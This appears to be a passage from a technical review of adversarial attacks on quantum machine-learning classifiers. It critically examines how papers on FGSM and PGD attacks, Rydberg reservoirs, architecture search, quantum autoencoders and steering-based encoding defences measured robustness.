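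An attacker might also try to exploit a device's particular errors. According to Ajmal and colleagues, Reers and Maußner found that adversarial examples tuned to one noise profile become less effective when the device's calibration or the connections between its qubits change. The attacks on Fez were built without a noise model, so they could not have overfit to one. But each batch ran under a single calibration, and nobody has repeated the test after Fez was recalibrated.

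### An iterative attack on trapped ions

Ajmal and colleagues ran only FGSM on Fez and left PGD to future work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call their attack iterative, but the algorithm they list computes the gradient once and takes one step. Ren and colleagues used iterative gradient ascent but stated no perturbation budget for images.

Brügmann, Herr and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, ran PGD examples on a quantum computer, the 12-qubit trapped-ion AQT Ibex. Their four-qubit classifier sorts small images of four symbols, with each image compressed to 16 numbers, and had 87.5% test accuracy in simulation. For each image, they ran 100 steps of 0.01 at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, stopping at the first budget that changed the label. They describe no random start, so the method is effectively BIM.

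The steps add up to exactly 1.0. At a budget of 0.1 the attack has many more steps than it needs, but at the largest budget a component can reach the edge only if it never reverses, so too few steps may explain some of the failures there. In simulation the attack changed the label of 840 out of 1,000 training images. The paper also reports that accuracy fell from 92.4% to 1.07%. The 1.07% equals 9 out of 840, so it seems to leave out the 160 images whose labels the attack did not change.

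For the hardware test, Brügmann and colleagues restricted the attack to inputs encoded in one type of rotation gate, because they also wanted to imitate the attack by physical interference. In simulation, this weaker attack succeeded on 338 of the 885 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They ran 50 of these 338 images, chosen at random, on the device.

| Input | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy on the device |
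|---|---|---|
| Original images | 100% (by selection) | 64% |
| Images attacked with PGD | 0% (by selection) | 56% |
| Original images with interference | not given | 68% |

The attack that had flipped every label in simulation caused the device to classify four fewer of the 50 images correctly, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the errors came from the device itself, which mislabelled 18 of the 50 original images. On average, its expectation values for the original images differed from the simulated ones by 0.31, while the attack moved the simulated values by 0.17.

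How they chose the budget probably made this worse. An attack that stops at the first successful budget leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where a small device error can move it back. Ajmal and colleagues used fixed budgets of 0.30 and 0.50 for every sample, which would have moved many samples well past the boundary. Their circuit on Fez also agreed far better with its simulation.

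The interference in the last row exploits crosstalk, in which the laser that rotates one ion also spills onto its neighbours and rotates them by about 1% as much. Someone sharing the machine could in principle rotate the neighbouring ions at the right moments and so change the victim's input without access to it. To shift an angle by 0.1 radians, the attacker would have to rotate the ions on both sides by 5 radians each. In this test, accuracy was slightly higher with the interference than without it, so the experiment does not show that such an attack causes errors.

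Brügmann and colleagues conclude that attacks built in simulation keep some of their effect on hardware and that noise lowers the rate of misclassification. They base this partly on further tests in a longer report. The results on Fez and Ibex can't show whether iterating makes an attack more fragile on a quantum device, as it did for printed photographs, because the two experiments differ in circuit, data, budget and noise, and neither team ran both FGSM and an iterative attack on the same device at the same budget.

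## Are quantum classifiers harder to fool than classical ones?

The evidence in several papers from 2025 and 2026 does not yet show that quantum classifiers are harder to fool than conventional ones, although the papers report that quantum classifiers, or new defences for them, resist FGSM, BIM or PGD well. Theory does not settle the question either, because the answer depends on which quantum states the classifier receives.

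### Random states in many dimensions

Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, argued that quantum classifiers become easier to fool as they gain qubits. Their proof concerns Haar-random states, which are drawn uniformly from all n-qubit states, each described by d = 2ⁿ amplitudes. When d is large, most states lie close to the boundary of any large region, an effect known as concentration of measure.

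For example, if a classifier reads one output qubit, the probability p of reading 0 averages ½ over Haar-random inputs, whatever the circuit. The standard deviation is 1/(2√(d + 1)), where d = 2ⁿ for n qubits, which is 0.031 for 8 qubits and 0.0005 for 20. Nearly every random state therefore lies close to p = ½, where the label changes.

Liu and Wittek write each random state as U|b⟩, where |b⟩ is a fixed starting state and U is a random unitary matrix, and they let the attacker alter U. If the attacker is to cause errors on at most a share R of the states, the permitted change ε must satisfy

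ε² < (4/d) ln(2/(μ(1 − R)))

μ is the share of states the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and ε is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. With μ = 0.05 and R = 0.5, ε must be below 0.26 for 8 qubits and below 0.004 for 20 qubits.

They convert this limit into a loss of fidelity of order 1/d², but the one-qubit example suggests a slower rate. The following check is not in their paper. An attack can change p by at most √(1 − F), the trace distance between the original and altered pure states. A typical random state therefore needs a trace distance of order 1/(2√d), or a fidelity loss of order 1/d. The conversion probably spreads the change in U over all d possible starting states, although the attacker needs to change only one.

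The rate affects how many copies of a state are needed to detect an attack. Liu and Wittek calculate that someone who receives states from an untrusted supplier needs of the order of d⁴ copies to rule out a harmful change, or about a trillion for 10 qubits. At the slower rate, the number would be of the order of d², or about a million. Either number grows exponentially with the number of qubits and could cancel a quantum computer's speed advantage.

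A practical objection is that nobody needs to classify random states. If p differs from ½ by 0.0005, it takes about a million runs to tell whether p is above or below ½, so a 20-qubit classifier of random states would hardly work even without an attacker. West, Tsang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*, point out that encoded real data fill only a small part of the space, where the states need not concentrate in this way. Their attacks on quantum classifiers of MNIST digits still succeeded.

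### Data from a smooth generator

In *Robust in Practice* (2020), Liao, Convy and colleagues replaced random states with a model of realistic data. In their model, a smooth function turns a list of independent Gaussian numbers into an image, as many image generators do, and each pixel sets the state of one qubit. Gaussian points also concentrate near boundaries, but on a scale that does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. If a classifier splits these points into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of each class lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the other, in any number of dimensions.

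The resulting change in the quantum state depends on how much the generator and the encoding stretch distances. Liao and colleagues find that robustness, measured by trace distance, falls as 1/√n with the number of qubits n. Going from 10 qubits to 1,000 would therefore reduce it by a factor of 10, whereas a decline of 1/2ⁿ would reduce it by a factor of about 10²⁹⁸. They conclude that people who classify real data should not worry about the extreme vulnerability of random states.

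However, their result only gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That distance is at most of order 1/√n and could be much smaller. The proof removes a reason to expect extreme vulnerability, but it does not guarantee any robustness.

Neither proof compares a quantum classifier with a conventional one on the same data. Liao and colleagues also note that an attacker who changes an image before the encoding is changing a classical input, so the classical theory of adversarial examples applies to the whole system. Almost all the experiments below change the image before the encoding.

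### Barren plateaus and noisy gradients

Concentration can also make a quantum classifier look more robust than it is. In a barren plateau, the gradients of a circuit's loss shrink exponentially as the circuit gains qubits or depth. Razavi-Far and colleagues call this a fundamental obstacle to training deep quantum circuits, especially random or highly entangled ones.

The parameter-shift rule gives a derivative as half the difference between two expectation values. In a random circuit, each value typically lies within about 1/√d of zero, where d = 2ⁿ for n qubits, so the derivative is about 0.02 for 10 qubits and 0.0007 for 20. The rule also applies to input features that set rotation angles, so an attacker can face the same small gradients as someone training the circuit.

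In an exact simulation, weak gradients do not hinder FGSM or BIM, because they use only the signs of the derivatives. On a quantum device, 1,000 runs per circuit setting leave an error of about 0.02 in each derivative. If the true derivatives and the errors are both normally distributed, about 75% of the signs would be right for 10 qubits and 51% for 20. FGSM on the larger circuit would do little better than random noise even if adversarial examples lay close by, which would be another form of gradient masking.

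A classifier that works cannot be flat everywhere. If its expectation value is +0.3 for one image and −0.3 for another, the value must fall by 0.6 between them. An evaluator can therefore look for masking by increasing the number of runs or transferring attacks from an exact simulation. The attacks below ran in simulation on at most 16 qubits, so a barren plateau probably does not explain their results unless the researchers estimated gradients from few measurements.

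### A reservoir of Rydberg atoms

In *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning*, Tariq, Talha and colleagues (2025) report that a partly quantum model was more accurate under attack than a conventional network. They simulated a row of eight Rydberg atoms (four to ten in some tests), which interact strongly when lasers excite them to a high-energy state. The atoms form a reservoir, a quantum system with no trainable parts.

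The program shrinks each image, cuts it into patches and reduces each patch to eight numbers, which set the laser detuning at each atom. It records expectation values for the 8 atoms and their 28 pairs at six moments, which gives 216 numbers per patch. It then averages these numbers over the patches, and a small conventional network learns to classify the images from the averages.

Tariq and colleagues attacked this model and a purely conventional network with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that flips the label. The data were MNIST digits, clothing images and handwritten Japanese characters. The model with the reservoir was more accurate at every budget up to 0.1, but it was also more accurate on unaltered images.

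Their summary measure, the average gap in accuracy over all budgets, does not separate higher accuracy before the attack from a smaller loss under it. If one model falls from 90% to 70% and another from 80% to 60%, the gap stays at ten points, even though both lose 20 points.

The gap also reportedly grows with the number of atoms. However, the number of classes increased along with the number of atoms in those tests, so the models were not doing the same task. With 100 images per class and 30% of them held out, a ten-class test has 300 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points around an accuracy of 80%.

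PGD took 100 steps of 0.001, which total 0.1, the largest budget. With a budget of 0.05, a pixel could reach the limit in 50 steps, leaving another 50, but at 0.1 it could reach the limit only if its gradient never changed sign. Tariq and colleagues do not report a longer run that would show whether the attack had converged.

They also do not explain how they carried the gradient back through the atoms to the image. If the software approximated or skipped that part, the attack on the partly quantum model was weaker than the attack on the conventional one. A further control would replace the atoms with a fixed conventional function that also produces 216 features. Shrinking and averaging the patches could remove fine perturbations without any quantum effect.

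### Circuits found by architecture search

*Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (Afane, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares quantum circuits with a conventional convolutional network under four attacks. Its program chooses a circuit's gates as well as its angles, and adds random changes of ±0.02 to the inputs during training. The tasks have two labels, and the quantum models take images of only 2 × 2, 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 pixels. The table gives accuracy on MNIST at an attack budget of 0.3. QuantumDARTS and DQAS are earlier search methods.

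| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Momentum method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search method | 98.0% | 91.8% | 88.7% | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| QuantumDARTS | 95.7% | 63.4% | 84.6% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| DQAS | 96.3% | 85.5% | 84.8% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Random circuit | 63.1% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 65.5% | 55.1% |
| Convolutional network | 99.3% | 61.8% | 14.3% | 38.1% | 31.0% |

The convolutional network does worst under every iterative attack, but the attacks may have been allowed to change its images more. Afane and colleagues scale pixels from 0 to 2π for the quantum models, so a change of 0.3 is 4.8% of the brightness range. They do not state the scale for the convolutional network. If it was the usual 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 would be 30% of the range.

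The two iterative attacks, PGD and BIM, also gave inconsistent results, although they are nearly the same method. Accuracy under PGD was 21 points higher than under BIM for QuantumDARTS, but 24 points lower for the convolutional network. The weaker attack on each model must have missed many adversarial examples. PGD was also much weaker than FGSM on QuantumDARTS, which is a standard sign of a faulty evaluation.

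The step size could be responsible. The published PGD algorithm moves each pixel by the full ε at every step. If ε is also the total budget, the attack has the same fault as BIM when α equals the budget.

Attacks transferred from a separate convolutional network are a second reason for caution. They lowered the tested convolutional network's accuracy to 28.1% with FGSM and 4.6% with PGD, below the white-box figures of 61.8% and 14.3%. The random circuit fell to 28.7% under transferred PGD, compared with 61.4% under white-box PGD. The transfer table has no data set label, but the data set is probably MNIST, because the new method's 95.6% accuracy under transferred FGSM is higher than its clean accuracy on every other data set.

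Training with random changes seemed to help the quantum circuits. Without it, accuracy under FGSM fell by 14.2 points for 4 qubits and 7.4 points for 9. Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no benefit from random noise on full-sized digits, but these images are much smaller. With four pixels, a random pattern of signs has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the FGSM pattern, and with nine pixels the chance is 1 in 512. Training with noise is therefore closer to adversarial training on the smallest images, which would fit the larger benefit with 4 qubits.

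### Two features and four corners

Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, attacked an even smaller classifier. Its inputs are points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, and each point's two coordinates set the rotation angles of two qubits. The circuit has four trainable angles, and it labelled 88 of 100 test points correctly.

Averaged over seven budgets (ε) from 0 to 0.5, FGSM and PGD each lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. This match is little evidence about whether iterating helps, because PGD's settings let it differ from FGSM only by moving some coordinate less far. With two features, the max-norm budget is a square around the original point, and FGSM moves to one of its corners unless a derivative is zero. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so it ends at the same corner if the gradient keeps its signs. If the gradient's sign for one coordinate reverses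 for a single step, that coordinate ends 0.8ε from where it started.

A problem this small does not need gradients. Testing a grid of 101 × 101 points inside each square would come very close to the worst case and would take about a million runs of a simulated two-qubit circuit. It would also avoid errors from noisy gradients. Catak and colleagues list 200 measurements per circuit, and if the attacks used that number, each derivative had an error of about 0.05. Where the slope is small, an error of that size could send the attack to the wrong corner.

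Catak and colleagues also tried what they call a quantum-state attack, which added random noise to the encoding angles. Accuracy rose slightly, by 0.4 points on average, and they conclude that the classifier is vulnerable to changes in its classical inputs but much less so to changes in the quantum state. However, FGSM changed the same angles by altering the coordinates, so the comparison is between random and directed changes.

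Adversarial training did not clearly help either. At a perturbation budget of 0.2, the ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers both had 84% accuracy under FGSM, although the paper's text describes gains of 2 to 5 percentage points around that budget.

### Limiting the trace distance

A true attack on the quantum state would search for the most harmful state within a permitted distance. In Li and Deng's description, the attacker looks for the unitary operation, within an allowed set, that raises the loss most. Catak and colleagues define robustness similarly in their theoretical section, with a limit on the trace distance, but they do not run such an attack.

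In the two-qubit encoding that Catak and colleagues use, changing both angles by 0.5 gives a fidelity of cos⁴(0.25), or 0.88, and a trace distance of 0.34. An attacker who may choose any state within that distance can choose the state FGSM produces, or a state that no pair of coordinates could produce, such as an entangled state. An optimised state attack is therefore at least as strong as FGSM here, contrary to the asymmetry they report.

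If a classifier reads one qubit and gives the right label with probability p = cos²θ, with p above ½, the nearest pure state that lowers this probability to ½ is at a trace distance of sin(45° − θ). This distance is 0.32 when p is 0.8 and 0.10 when p is 0.6. Under this threat model, robustness depends only on how far p is from ½, and an evaluator can calculate it without any gradient.

Liao and colleagues also consider an attacker who intercepts the many copies of a state that a classifier needs and replaces some of them. If each original copy gives the correct reading with probability 0.8, replacing 37.5% of them with copies that always give the wrong reading lowers the average to 0.5. Neither attack has an obvious equivalent in pixels. In their encoding, changing every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range gives a trace distance of 0.45 for 9 pixels and almost 1 for 784, so the same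 limit on pixel changes allows larger changes to the state as the image grows.

### Transfer to a rotationally equivariant model

In *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026) attacked a quantum classifier that gives the same answer when an image is rotated by any multiple of 45°. Earlier studies had found that some quantum models resist attacks generated using conventional networks, possibly because the two rely on different features. This symmetry makes it easier to work out which features the classifier uses.

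The encoding samples each image at eight points on each of many concentric rings. The classifier can use the average brightness of a ring because turning the image does not change it. It can also use how brightness varies between points relative to the rest of the image, but not the absolute direction of a feature.

Krumtünger and colleagues tested which of these features matter by altering the images. Shuffling the eight values within every ring, which keeps the averages but destroys the other patterns, lowered accuracy on MNIST from 84% to 35%. Subtracting each ring's average instead lowered it to 55%. On a set of microscope images, accuracy was originally 98% and stayed above 80% after either change.

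One study tested a quantum model on FGSM and PGD examples made on four conventional models. A linear classifier was enough to produce strong attacks. Quantum models trained on images without ring averages withstood these attacks better than those trained on ordinary images, and models trained on shuffled images did worse. Ring averages therefore seem to be fragile features that the quantum model shares with the linear one. Respecting rotations did not by itself make the quantum model robust.

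A transferred example that fools the target proves that the target is vulnerable, but one that fails shows only that the surrogate's weak directions differ from the target's. Here PGD again took ten steps of ε/10 for budgets of 0.01 or more, so it needed all ten to reach the full budget, even against the surrogate. Attacks from the two convolutional networks were weaker, possibly because they altered the original pixels rather than the sampled ring values.

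The proposed remedy has the same limit. When Krumtünger and colleagues removed the ring averages from the final measurement, accuracy improved under attacks from all four surrogates. The change may only have removed the feature that the surrogates' attacks exploited. A white-box attacker could target the remaining patterns, and Krumtünger and colleagues leave that test to future work.

They also tried adversarial training with FGSM examples made on the linear classifier. The trained model was more accurate on images attacked through that classifier than on unaltered ones. They suggest that training on so many attacked images shifted the decision boundary. Label leaking through the fixed linear classifier could also explain this result.

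### A quantum autoencoder as a defence

Defences tested in 2026 raise the question of whether the attacker computed the gradient of the whole system or only of the undefended classifier. Attackers had already broken several conventional image-cleaning defences by including the cleaning step in the attack.

In *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders*, Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) place a quantum autoencoder in front of a ten-qubit classifier. The autoencoder compresses the image's state into fewer qubits, resets the others and rebuilds the image, which should discard patterns that did not occur in the clean training data. A second version, QAE++, also rejects an image when its confidence score is low. The score depends on both how well the image compressed and the gap between the classifier's two highest outputs.

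The table gives results for a 100-layer classifier on 8,000 MNIST images attacked with FGSM. The last column, calculated from the third, is the score for rejecting every image.

| Budget ε | No defence | Quantum autoencoder | Conventional autoencoder | QAE++ score | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.2% | 66.7% | 62.0% | 66.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.7% | 44.9% | 35.4% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
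| 0.25 | 0.1% | 31.1% | 23.8% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

Without a defence, the quantum classifier was easy to fool. At a budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 0.1%, like softmax regression's in the 2014 experiments and below the maxout network's 10.6%. The comparison is rough because the image sizes differ.

The QAE++ score rises from 55% to 78% as the attack gets stronger because Andrews and colleagues count a rejection as correct whenever the classifier would have been wrong. At ε = 0.30, QAE++ accepted and correctly labelled only 494 of the 8,000 images (6.2%). It also accepted 503 that it mislabelled, so a system that rejected every image would have scored slightly higher.

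The reported gain of up to 68 points over a conventional autoencoder is the difference between this score and the conventional version's plain accuracy, because the conventional version had no option to reject. Without rejection, the quantum autoencoder's accuracy was about 7 points higher on MNIST at ε = 0.30 but 14 points lower on clothing images (3.2% against 17.5%).

Andrews and colleagues describe no attack that computes gradients through the autoencoder, so their results show how well it cleans up adversarial examples generated without accounting for it. Its encoder and decoder are ordinary simulated circuits, so an attacker with full knowledge could include them in the gradient calculation.

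### Stopping the encoding early

*Controlled Steering-Based State Preparation for Adversarial-Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (Sanjaya, Parvatham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that changes how images are encoded. It couples the data qubits to an extra qubit, measures and resets the extra qubit, and repeats. Each round steers the data qubits closer to the state that encodes the image. The defence stops before they reach that state, on the theory that stopping early affects a small perturbation more than it affects the image.

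They chose the strength and number of rounds so that clean accuracy fell by less than ten points. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1 and 20 steps of 0.02, which leave ample room to change direction, accuracy rose by as much as 40.2 points. That largest gain was on clothing images, for a hybrid model with a small quantum first layer followed by a conventional convolutional network, and its clean accuracy fell by 7.8 points. A fully quantum classifier of two MNIST digits gained 33.1 points and lost only 0.05 points of clean accuracy.

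Sanjaya and colleagues state that they generated the attacks on the original, undefended model. The attacker knew everything about that model but did not account for the steering, so these are transfer attacks on the defended system.

One of Sanjaya and colleagues' plots fits this reading. As the number of steering rounds increased, accuracy under FGSM first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the encoding letting more of the perturbation through as it nears completion. But with more rounds, the defended model also becomes more like the model used to build the attack, so the adversarial examples should transfer better. An attack that differentiates through the steering rounds could distinguish between the two explanations, but they do not report one.
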